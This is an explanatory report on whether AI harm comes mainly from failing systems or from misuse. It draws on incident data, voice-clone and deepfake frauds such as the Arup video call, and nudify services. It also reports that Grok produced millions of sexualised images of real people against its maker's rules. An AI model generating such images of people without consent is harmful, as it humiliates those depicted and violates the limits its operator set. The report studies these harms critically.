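# Generative AI misuse and the claim that AI harm comes mainly from systems that fail

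## The claim that AI harms people because it does not work

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. Misusing one means deliberately using it to do harm, for example, by cloning a voice to defraud someone, making sexual images of a person without their consent, or fabricating footage of a politician. Other research concerns AI that hurts people because it malfunctions or could never have done the job. Taken to its strong form, that research leads to the view that AI in use today does harm mainly because it does not work as claimed. This report calls that view the failure thesis.

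AI has harmed people both by failing and by working as its users intended. Michigan used an algorithm called MIDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims, and it wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened to Brian Russell, one of the people accused. He had to file for bankruptcy, and two years passed before the state cleared him. *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, a 2023 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a scam in which the software worked. Scammers cloned a 39-year-old man's voice and told his elderly parents that he urgently needed money for legal fees. The parents paid 21,000 Canadian dollars.

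### What the case against "functionality" is

Raji and colleagues complain that critics of AI tend to overlook cases like Russell's. Critics often assume that a deployed system works and then argue about whether it is fair, explainable or open to abuse, a habit Raji and colleagues call the functionality assumption. Promoters of AI can be expected to make this assumption, but the researchers also found it among scholars and regulators. They cite a survey of AI ethics guidelines, few of which acknowledged that a system might not work as advertised. Where the guidelines dealt with preventing harm, they focused mainly on bad actors using working tools. Audits of hiring software check that protected groups pass at a high enough rate and rarely mention whether anyone has validated the predictions.

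A product that does not work, unlike one that does, has no benefits for people to weigh against its costs. In the United States, consumer protection and warranty law already offer ways to take legal action against the seller.

From 283 incidents dating from 2012 to 2021, Raji and colleagues built a taxonomy with four families of failure:

- Impossible tasks. Nobody can build a system that reads criminality off a face, because the face does not carry the information. Predictive policing is arguably impossible in practice, since accurate data on when and where crimes occur does not exist.
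- Engineering failures, which cover bad design, bad implementation and missing safety features. Idaho built a formula to limit disability assistance from records so poor that its makers first had to throw two-thirds of them away.
- Failures after deployment. Conditions change, an adversary attacks the system, or users do something its designers had not planned for.
- Communication failures. The startup ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping to small businesses while dozens of human accountants did most of the work.

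Raji and colleagues discuss deliberate misuse in one short passage, placing it among the fears that assume AI works. They granted that there was a credible threat of language models producing hyper-realistic content for misinformation campaigns. But they thought the concern centred on "hyped narratives" and drew attention away from more mundane hazards, such as a Google search model that answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do. Later evidence supports their view that the threat was credible more than their complaint about hype. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google, collected 191 reported cases from January 2023 to March 2024 and found that the most common tactic was impersonating a real person. However, most of the impersonators used voice and video generators, while Raji and colleagues were writing about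 language models in 2022.

Three claims are easy to confuse: that critics overlook failure, that most present harm comes from failure (the failure thesis), and that all present harm does. Raji and colleagues make a good case for the first. They also write that deployed systems "often" do not work, but they do not estimate how much of the total harm these failures cause.

A single harmful system that works, such as the one involved in the parents' loss of 21,000 dollars, is enough to refute the claim that all AI harm comes from systems that fail. More examples of voice cloning can't show that critics had been paying attention to failure, which requires reading what the critics wrote. The failure thesis says that harm comes mainly from systems that fail, so a few counterexamples don't refute it. Refuting it requires showing that working systems cause a large amount of harm compared with broken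 ones, and defending it requires the same comparison.

### Working for whom

All of this presumes that the voice software worked. "Work" can mean that a system serves its user, that it meets its maker's specification, or that it is safe for the people it affects. The voice cloner served the scammers, and it presumably met its specification, since it produced speech that sounded like the sample, but it was not safe for the parents.

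Whether other products work can depend on whose aims they are judged by. *How to spot real value in AI*, Murray's report for MIT Sloan on a talk by Narayanan, mentions AI-generated foraging guides with dangerous advice about which mushrooms are safe to eat. The text generator produced a book that someone could sell but that failed its readers. If an image generator's rules forbid sexual images of real people and it makes one anyway, it does what its user wanted but violates its maker's specification. An app sold for "undressing" women in photographs does what both its user and its maker want.

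Raji and colleagues had the same difficulty and did not settle on one definition of a working system. Fitness for intended use is inadequate because some intended uses are impossible, and meeting the vendor's claims is inadequate because the vendor's specification may fall short of the problem. They considered meeting the expectations of everyone with a stake too broad, since it would include AI ethics generally. They listed failures instead, and two items on the list appear to leave room for misuse.

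Raji and colleagues count a missing safety feature as a kind of failure. One example is a Nest Labs smoke and carbon monoxide detector that its owner could silence with a wave of the hand. Tests showed that other movements could silence it by accident, nothing in the design prevented this, and a recall followed in 2014. Raji and colleagues put welfare algorithms without a working appeals process in the same group. They also discuss the Las Vegas police, who in one year used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches. Designers can "preempt misuse" with instructions, warnings or error conditions, they write, and a system without them "does not function properly". The police were looking for suspects and did not intend to harm anyone with the software, so this remark does not cover fraud as it stands. But it could easily be extended to say that a voice cloner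 that never checks for the speaker's consent also lacks a safety feature.

If every system that lets someone come to harm has thereby failed, then all AI harm is failure by definition. This removes the counterexample, but it also means that nobody needs to examine any cases to decide whether the failure thesis is true.

A narrower version of the claim counts a missing safeguard (a measure that stops a system from producing or spreading harmful output) as a failure only if a specific measure was available, would probably have prevented the harm, and was left out by the maker. People can check this version product by product, and it will be true of some products. The comparison with the smoke alarm is still strained, because a failsafe makes the alarm better for its buyer, while a consent check protects a stranger and makes the voice cloner worse for the scammer using it. If the model is open,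 meaning anyone can download and alter it, a user can also remove the safeguard. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about watermarks, the hidden marks that some image generators leave in their output.

The misuse recorded in 2023 and early 2024 gives limited support to the attempt to rescue the claim. In nearly nine of ten cases that Marchal and colleagues collected, people exploited the tools' capabilities rather than attacking the tools. The attacks were mostly demonstrations by researchers. Marchal and colleagues found only two real-world compromises, though they warn that others may have gone unreported. So most misusers do not seem to have broken through a safeguard. Either there was none in the way or it did not cover what they asked for. It may be fair to blame a company for a missing safeguard, but that is quite different from what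 went wrong with MIDAS, and a tool that does what its user asks still has to be judged by weighing its harms against its benefits.

### Snake oil and capable tools

The account in *AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) lends support to the failure thesis mainly for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast what will happen to people in order to guide decisions about them. Narayanan and Kapoor use "snake oil" for AI that does not and cannot work as advertised. They find it mostly in predictive AI, and write that these systems often do "not work at all". One such system estimated that an 85-year-old patient would be ready to leave care in seventeen days. On the eighteenth day she was in severe pain and could not push a walker unaided, but her insurance payments stopped anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor describe generative AI differently, as making genuine and remarkable progress but still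 being "immature, unreliable, and prone to misuse" as a product.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the failure thesis is roughly true of predictive AI and unproven for generative AI, and it makes little sense to ask whether it is true of "AI". They compare the situation to a world where the only word for transport is "vehicle". People there argue over whether vehicles are good for the environment, but one side means bicycles and the other means trucks.

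The division is not quite exact. In 2013 the insurer Allstate wanted to use predictive AI to set rates in Maryland. This produced a "suckers list" of customers whose premiums would rise sharply, with people over 62 heavily overrepresented. Maryland rejected the plan as discriminatory. Narayanan and Kapoor think the new prices would likely have raised the company's revenue, so the predictive AI worked for Allstate.

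Narayanan's advice to business audiences, as Murray reports it, allows for such cases. He suggests asking whether a tool works as claimed and whether it could cause harm even if it does. Software that claims to detect AI-written student essays fails the first test. His example for the second is mass surveillance by facial recognition, which he says "now works really, really well" and is harmful partly for that reason. Raji and colleagues had cited facial recognition as an example of failure, pointing to a wrongful arrest and a New York transit pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. The two accounts are compatible. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, still lists the arrest of a Florida crabber, Robert Dillon, in August 2024 after an allegedly false match. Better accuracy should reduce arrests like Dillon's, but it also makes surveillance more effective.

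Whether an AI tool works as claimed hardly matters for uses that are malicious from the start. In the 2023 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor rank these uses by four factors: how far AI lowers the cost of the act, whether it gives the attacker a new capability, whether the harm depends on scale or wide distribution, and how well existing defences hold up. Their summary post, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, calls this a "four-factor test". In spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages tailored to one person, language models make the messages cheaper and more convincing. But mail filters also check the sender and other metadata, browsers have had phishing protection since the mid-2000s, and operating systems apply their own protections when someone opens a downloaded file. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that AI makes spear phishing radically more effective, and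 they worry more about voice scams and sexual images.

The test assumes the tool works and measures what AI adds to what people could already do. This is more useful for setting priorities than asking whether the software malfunctioned. The essay also gives an example of harm that involves neither failure nor misuse. Beauty filters on Instagram and TikTok work as intended and nobody using them intends harm, but the filters have made users feel worse about their bodies.

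*AI Scams Are the Point*, The New Republic's review of the book, objects to sorting AI by whether it works. The reviewer writes that readers need to know when AI works, but also "who controls it and to what ends". Police forces, border agencies and armies may want predictive systems for purposes that don't depend on accuracy, such as cover for decisions they would have made anyway. One of the book's own examples fits this objection. Automated decisions led Michigan's tax authority to collect $21 million incorrectly between 2013 and 2015, and a wrong decision that brings in money is not obviously a malfunction to the agency collecting it.

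Narayanan and Kapoor already address part of the review's criticism in their book. They suggest that the length-of-stay predictions may have begun as a check on nursing homes and then turned into a way to "squeeze pennies out of the system". The New Republic itself reports that they regard the exploitation of the workers who label data and test models as the greatest tangible risk from AI. That harm does not depend on whether the finished product works. The review's criticism does hold for their remedies. They want to reduce the demand for snake oil among underfunded and failing institutions, which does little about an institution that is getting what it wants from AI.

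### Why counting incidents does not settle "mainly"

Counting cases in the two collections discussed so far cannot test the failure thesis, because one was built to include only failures and the other only misuse. Raji and colleagues started from a repository of over 800 cases and kept the 283 in which the technology was claimed to be AI or data-driven and its failure had caused the harm. Those 283 are about 35% of the repository, but that is not the share of AI harm due to failure, because the researchers also excluded cases in which the technology was not claimed to be AI or data-driven. Marchal and colleagues defined misuse to exclude harm from malfunctions.

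Public incident databases record both misuse and system failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) merged three of them into a set of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026 and used language models to sort each incident by type of risk. Malicious actors and misuse accounted for 43% of the incidents, and AI system safety, the category that includes failures, accounted for 13%.

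That result is weaker evidence against the failure thesis than it looks. The 13% leaves out false or misleading output and security vulnerabilities, which Allmendinger and colleagues group with system failures elsewhere in the paper. Misuse also leads system safety only when all recorded incidents are counted. They were most interested in the 1,901 incidents they could match to companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and among those misuse falls to 8% and system safety rises to 30%. This is mainly because 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents name no company as provider or deployer of the AI.

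The ranking depends just as much on how broadly the categories are defined. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset built from news reports, the largest single category is lack of capability or robustness, at about 20%. Combining cyberattacks and weapons with fraud and scams makes misuse the largest, at about 30%. Combining lack of capability with false information and security vulnerabilities, as Allmendinger and colleagues do, makes failure the largest, at about 40%. The ranking also depends on which incidents are included. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* covers the AI Incident Database, one of the three sources that Allmendinger and colleagues merged, and classifies 35% of incidents under malicious actors and 22% under system failures. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) used only 133 incidents from the same database, all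 involving systems in production, and found that unreliable outputs and biases were the most common.

The trend is better established than any of these levels. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents involving fraud and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to lack of capability or robustness fell. Malicious actors account for 57% of the incidents reported in 2025. Raji and colleagues' cases end in 2021, about when these shares began to change.

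The AI Incident Database is a record of reports, however, and Atherton, who writes its roundups, asks readers not to take his groupings as measures of frequency. The batch for May to July 2026 contains a cluster of political fakes from Kosovo largely because he went looking for them. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, this kind of collection favours acute, legally visible and alarming events. A fake video of a prime minister is public as soon as it appears, while a wrongly refused benefit may be known only to one household and a caseworker. This bias probably makes misuse look more common relative to failure than it is, though covert misuse also goes unreported.

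Each row below is one entry in the AI Incident Database, and the figures are as reported or alleged.

| Entry | Kind of harm | People |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned daughter's voice in a fake kidnapping call, San Francisco Bay Area | Misuse | One mother defrauded |
| Discord's moderation system bans users over harmless images | Failure | More than 8,000 |
| Romance scam ring in Taiwan uses voice-changing software | Misuse | More than 20,000 |
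| Google's earthquake alerts underestimate the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake | Failure | Millions without an urgent warning |

The entries are evenly split between failure and misuse, but failure affected far more people, entirely because of the earthquake alerts. Without those alerts, misuse affected more people, about 20,000 to 8,000. Adding MIDAS, which affected about 20,000 people, puts failure ahead again. Counting people also treats a lost chat account as equal to stolen savings, so the count would need some weighting for severity. Some of the data for a better count already exists. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes incident data from MIT with fields for the number of people and severity ratings from 0 to 5. A better count would first require deciding whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*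 (2026) lists as an open question.

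## Fraud with cloned voices and faked video calls

In January 2024 criminals took about US$25.6 million from Arup, a British engineering firm, by showing an employee a video meeting full of deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings of real people saying things they never said. Unlike a count of incidents, the Hong Kong police's description of this fraud is detailed enough to examine how a working system caused harm and what might have stopped it.

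### The Arup video call

The fraud started with a message to a man in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office. The sender posed as the company's chief financial officer in Britain and wrote that a secret transaction had to go ahead, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first. Then he joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

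Everyone on the call except the employee was fake. Police said the criminals had used deepfake software to imitate the executives from video and audio found on YouTube, according to the Hong Kong Free Press (HKFP, 2024). In the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, the security secretary said that the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance, so the employee never interacted with anyone. The false chief financial officer spent most of the time giving instructions and ended the meeting in a hurry, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. The fraudsters then sent more payment instructions by instant message. Within a week the employee had made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud days later, when he contacted headquarters, China Daily (2024) reported.

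The criminals were only playing a recording, so one question from the employee would probably have exposed them. Tyler Chan, a senior police inspector, told reporters that subordinates generally don't interrupt their bosses, and that scammers leave straight after giving orders so that nobody asks for clarification. Arup's payment process didn't stop any of the 15 payments either. The government's answer mentions only the employee's own authorisation, so it is unclear whether Arup's rules also required a second signature or a call back to London.

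In the World Economic Forum interview *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025), Arup's chief information officer called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering". Social engineering means manipulating people instead of breaking into computers, and the criminals had not broken into any of Arup's. He considers the crime as old as written history. AI still seems to have mattered, since the employee doubted the written message and paid only after the video call.

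### A second voice to confirm the first

In the largest frauds to surface in 2026, a second fake person vouched for the first. The best-sourced case is a US indictment unsealed in November. Prosecutors allege that three people and their accomplices took about $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). They allegedly used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice or image, told an employee about a confidential deal, and had the employee contact a lawyer at a large international firm, whom they also impersonated to make the deal look real. The alleged losses include $11.6 million from a British financial technology company and $4.8 million from a hospital system in Missouri. No court has convicted any of the three on these charges, which lawyers for one of them deny, according to *A fake CEO, then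 a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026).

Much of the alleged work needed no AI. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an approach to a New York investment bank that began with an email in the chief executive's name, sent through an electronic signature service with a nondisclosure agreement attached. If an employee asked whether anyone else had signed, the fake lawyer was to answer from a handwritten script that the boss had expected the question and that nobody had signed yet. This made checking with a colleague feel like going behind the boss's back. The group was after about $2.85 million. Brinsa writes that an employee authorised a wire, but the bank's back office stopped it.

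Nobody stopped the money in time at Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian lender Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) puts the sum at €95 million, of which about €36 million is still missing. The evidence is weaker than in the American case, because Reuters relied on two unnamed sources and Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) follows another newspaper's reconstruction. The reported steps were these:

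1. In February 2026 Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive. It asked for urgent transfers for an international deal and alluded to technical problems that kept Intesa from acting itself.
2. A man phoned, claiming to be the managing partner of a law firm's Italian branch. The chairman knew the real lawyer personally and thought he recognised the voice.
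3. Emails in the law firm's name supplied the account details.
4. The chairman told the finance director to start the transfers, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

Only the voice in the second step reportedly came from AI. The fourth step also exposes a weakness in rules that require two people to approve a payment. The finance director's order came from the real chairman, so checking the sender would not have helped, and someone would have had to call Intesa's chief executive.

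### Calls to families

Fraudsters use the same approach on families, for smaller sums. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the parents who lost 21,000 Canadian dollars and a couple who believed that kidnappers had their 15-year-old daughter. The callers demanded a ransom of $1 million. The couple found out that she was safe before they paid, so they did not need to recognise that the voice was cloned.

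By 2026 police were dealing with organised groups. In September Greek police broke up a gang that had cloned the voices of victims' relatives, and estimated its takings at more than €1 million, according to Enikos' *To ελληνικό FBI «ξεσκέπασε» AI απάτη-«μαμούθ»* (2026). AI's role in any single call to a family is harder to establish, because often nobody has recorded the call and a frightened parent can mistake a stranger's crying for their child's.

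### Whether listeners can tell

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested how well people recognise clones when they are not frightened. They cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial product from ElevenLabs, using only two short recordings of each person. They then ran two studies with a total of 604 listeners.

In the identity study, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be artificial. The median listener answered "same person" for 100% of pairs in which one real speaker appeared twice, and for 83% of pairs that put a real speaker next to a clone of their voice. The figure was only 11% for two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not answering "same person" by default.

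In the naturalness study, 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Unlike fraud victims, these listeners knew that some of the voices were fake. They did somewhat better with longer clips, but the average clip lasted only about five seconds.

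The listeners were also hearing strangers, and a parent or business partner who knows the voice might find a clone easier to catch. Familiarity did not protect Fideuram's chairman, if the reports are right, but one case can't show whether it usually helps. The clones were also made in 2024, and later ones are unlikely to be easier to spot.

Cloning a voice without permission takes little effort. The fake Biden call of January 2024 was made with an ElevenLabs service that cost as little as $5 a month, and any consent check the company had did not prevent it. A stricter check might have prevented the call, but users of open-source software could remove such a check. Arup's chief information officer used open-source tools to make a rough live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes. If a missing safeguard counts as a failure only when it would probably have prevented the harm, frauds committed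 with open-source tools do not involve such a failure.

### How the 2023 predictions have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 that voice cloning gave scammers a new capability, since earlier tools were worse, harder to get and unable to clone a voice in real time. They also argued that voice scams do harm without scale or wide distribution. The Fideuram case, in which scammers used a few messages and one phone call to move €95 million out of the company, strongly supports the second claim. Scale still helps scammers, though, and prosecutors allege that the group in the American case targeted thousands of companies.

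The claim about a new capability has held up too, although the criminals who defrauded Arup needed only a recording, not real-time cloning. Faking a whole meeting of recognisable colleagues would still have been very hard without AI. A live clone is more useful when a fake lawyer has to talk an employee through a deal, and the 2026 cases look closer to the essay's claim.

The proposed defences have done less well. The essay suggested filtering scam calls and considered educating people the most robust measure. Call filters do not cover WhatsApp messages or video meetings that the victim chooses to join, and the listening results suggest that teaching people to hear the flaws in a cloned voice would help little. Hong Kong police recommend asking the person on screen to turn their head, testing them with questions, and phoning to verify any request for money. Only the phone call will still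 work once fakes can move and talk convincingly, provided the victim dials a number they already had.

The essay's doubts about AI and spear phishing rested partly on an attack's need for a payload, such as a link or an attachment, which existing defences can catch. All the large frauds above began with a written message, and these messages mostly asked for a conversation. A filter looking for malicious code would find nothing in a request to join a meeting. The argument may well be right about phishing that steals passwords or card details, but it gives little reason to expect existing defences to catch messages that set up a fake call.

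The same cases support the essay's view that writing the message was never the hard part, since any competent fraudster can write a note about a confidential deal. To find out whether fraudsters steal more money with AI-written messages, researchers would have to send human-written and AI-written messages to comparable groups of people and record what happens after they click. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that analyses of AI phishing tend to stop at the click, as if it were a successful attack.

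*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, plays down the effect of AI on political misinformation. Four of its 78 cases were financial scams using faked politicians, and a note at the end sets these aside because scams have "very different dynamics". There, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that more sophisticated videos could make scams more convincing. The Arup employee's change of mind after the video call fits that well. Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders have other tools against scams, such as removing networks of scammers from online platforms, and that some platforms arguably underinvest in them.

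### Why a tool that usually fails can still pay

A fraudster can profit even when almost every call fails. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 automated calls at 10 cents each cost $1,000. If one call in 1,000 succeeds and each success brings in $2,000, the fraudster takes in $20,000.

If a call costs $0.10 and a successful one brings in $2,000, an offender breaks even when one call in 20,000 succeeds. A voice system can therefore be too unreliable for ordinary uses, such as customer service, and still be profitable for an offender.

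The formula also shows why lower costs can matter even if AI makes calls no more persuasive. Suppose that a human caller costs $5 a call and succeeds just as often. Then 10,000 calls cost $50,000 and bring in only $20,000, so nobody would make them. At 10 cents a call, the same fraud makes a profit of $19,000. A real fraudster also has to pay for laundering and risks arrest, so the true break-even rate is higher.

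Most of the imposter scams that Americans reported for 2025 took no money, but the rest cost victims $3.5 billion (Agostino, 2026, *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year*).

### What the loss figures measure

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Of these, 22,364 referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. That is about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the money, so the average loss in an AI complaint was roughly twice the overall average. The center's report on the 2025 complaints was the first in the center's 25 years to devote a section to AI, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026).

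Whether a complaint mentions AI is weak evidence of whether the fraud involved it. Some victims will blame AI when the caller used a real human voice. Others will never learn that the voice was artificial, especially if the clone was good. Even when AI was used, the complaint cannot show whether the victim would have paid without it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. The FTC says more than 1 million of these reports concerned imposters. Its categories, such as business and government impersonation, are based on whom the fraudster pretended to be, so they don't separate AI clones from human actors. Adding the FTC's loss total to the FBI's would risk counting some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies.

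Both totals leave out unreported fraud. An FTC official says that reported losses are a fraction of actual ones, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for this using the FBI's data, and estimated total losses of $148.2 billion and AI-enabled losses of $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both estimates are about seven times the FBI's figures, so AI's share remains about 4%. The correction also doesn't account for victims who reported a fraud without realising that AI was involved.

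Deepfake fraud looks much smaller when measured by cases instead of money. Police in Hong Kong recorded three frauds involving deepfakes from January to November 2024, according to the Hong Kong government, and one of them was presumably the HK$200 million Arup case. The government's *LCQ9* of October 2025 reports 20,760 deception cases of all kinds in the first half of that year.

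## Sexual images made without consent

*The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornography. Henry Ajder led the work as head of research at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed tools for detecting deepfakes. Most discussion of deepfakes at the time was about politics and fraud, and Ajder complained that people were forgetting "a very real, very current phenomenon that is harming a lot of women" (Tech Times, 2019).

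### What the 2019 count measured

The Deeptrace team searched the ten most popular pornography sites for the word "deepfake" and found 802 videos. Nine sites devoted to deepfake pornography hosted another 13,254. The team found about 620 deepfake videos of other kinds, and probably missed more of those than of the pornography. A YouTube search for "deepfake" returned many videos that only discussed deepfakes, so the team looked at channels that specialised in making them. This method would not have found an unlabelled fake posted by an ordinary account to mislead people.

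The team's count may include videos made without AI from two of the pornography sites. Ajder acknowledged in IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* that the team had largely skipped the dark web and had searched little beyond English-language sites. The 96% is therefore a share of the videos that were easy to find on the open web in one summer. It excludes still images and anything people shared privately, and it doesn't measure how common the abuse is today.

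Everyone in the pornographic videos the team analysed was a woman, and 99% worked in entertainment. The 99% figure partly reflects the method, because the team took names from the videos' titles and looked them up in Wikidata, an online database that is much better for identifying famous people than private ones.

In 2019, one deepfake service still needed 250 photographs of the target and two days of processing. Ajder told Fortune (2019) that most deepfake videos were not yet good enough to fool most people. But an app called DeepNude could already turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds. It could not do the same to men because its makers had trained it on images of women. They soon withdrew the app, but by then copies were circulating.

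### Why nobody has to be deceived

A sexual deepfake can do harm even if everyone knows it is fake, whereas a fraudster using a cloned voice has to convince someone to get any money. DeepNude marked even the images from its $50 version as fake, yet its makers claimed about 95,000 active users in June 2019. Siddharth Garg, a researcher at New York University, told IEEE Spectrum that viewers had to suspend disbelief to find a face swap convincing, which people watching pornography readily do.

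The law professor Danielle Citron, whom Ajder and colleagues quote, says the videos convey to people that "their bodies are not their own" and can make it hard to stay online, keep a job or feel safe. Madung, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, argues that the wrong begins with making the image and proposes a right "not to be generated", which would be violated even if nobody else ever saw the image.

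A convincing fake can do further damage, for example if an employer believes it is real. But the image would still humiliate the person shown even if it carried a visible label or a perfect detector identified it as fake. The software "works" here only in the sense that the user got the picture he asked for.

### Services that undress people for a fee

Many websites now sell what DeepNude offered. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 sites where users can upload a picture of a real person and get back a sexualised image or video. Together, the sites averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. They typically need only one photograph. Most provide a few images for free and then charge, sometimes as little as $1 a picture.

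Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reports just over 10 million visits to ten of the top sites in October 2025. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month, to the ten busiest sites it studied. Part of the gap probably comes from the institute's broader definition, which includes face-swapping tools, clothes changers and general image editors that lack safeguards. Many visitors to those tools may have wanted something harmless. Neither figure measures how many sexual images people made.

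Mainstream companies help these services find customers. Indicator found more than 25,000 ads for them on Meta's platforms in 2025, and six of the ten leading sites let users log in with a Google account. A quarter of the visits to the ten busiest sites the institute studied came from unpaid search results. In March 2026 the institute's researchers could easily find nudify apps in the Apple and Google app stores, but by June the same searches no longer returned them.

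It is harder to judge whether Grok worked as intended than whether these sites do, because the company that ran Grok had rules against the kind of images it produced.

### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Users can call on Grok's X account in a reply to anyone's post. In August 2025 xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content to Grok's website. X users' requests for Grok to undress people in photographs escalated throughout December, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). On 29 December X offered users a feature for altering real photographs, Newswav reported.

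A user could write "put her in a bikini" under a woman's picture, and Grok would post the altered version in the same thread. The woman received a notification each time (DiResta and Szóka, 2026, *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability*). According to SpaceDaily, an author named Dixon said that users first had Grok change her hair or makeup, and later had it put her in a thong and enlarge her hips. Grok did refuse some requests, such as one to show her in a "rape factory".

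Musk first warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Around 9 January X limited image generation to paying users, and on 14 January it added restrictions on undressing real people. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half at the end of December to under 10% by 13–14 January.

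The new restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). Reuters found that Grok was still making sexualised images of people without their consent, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026). In June WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos of well-known women on Grok's website, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused WIRED's test prompts, while Google's Gemini refused one and complied with another.

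Ajder said of the June findings that Grok and X may have made some changes but "still have not done a sufficient job" to match other mainstream tools. Other researchers told WIRED that the filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also found that Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling requests to undress real people on X, although users posted more than 15,000 of these requests in March.

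### How many images Grok made

Estimates of the number of images differ mainly because they measure different things. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) measured a share and gave no total. Conger and colleagues in the New York Times classified a sample and extrapolated the result to everything Grok had posted, as did the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group. TechSpot reported an hourly rate from the researcher Genevieve Oh.

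| Estimate | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | An AI model classified 20,000 images; manual check of 100 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models classified 525,000 of 4.4 million images; manual check of a selection | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | An AI model classified a random 20,000 of about 4.6 million images | About 3 million sexualised images of women, men and children |
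| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours | Analysis of images Grok posted on X | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |

The two totals are closer than they look, because almost two million of the center's three million images showed women. The center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise, since it rests on 101 images in the sample. Oh's figure of 6,700 fits the other estimates far better as an hourly rate than as a daily total, which is how Indicator reports it. At 6,700 an hour, the total over nine days would be about 1.4 million images.

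None of these estimates shows how many images were made without consent, because the classifiers used only the pictures. Some adult performers had asked Grok to undress photographs of themselves, but Daily Maverick's *Harmscapes* (2026) called all 1.8 million images nonconsensual. Many probably were. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok came from someone who had not written the original post, though this figure covers replies on every subject.

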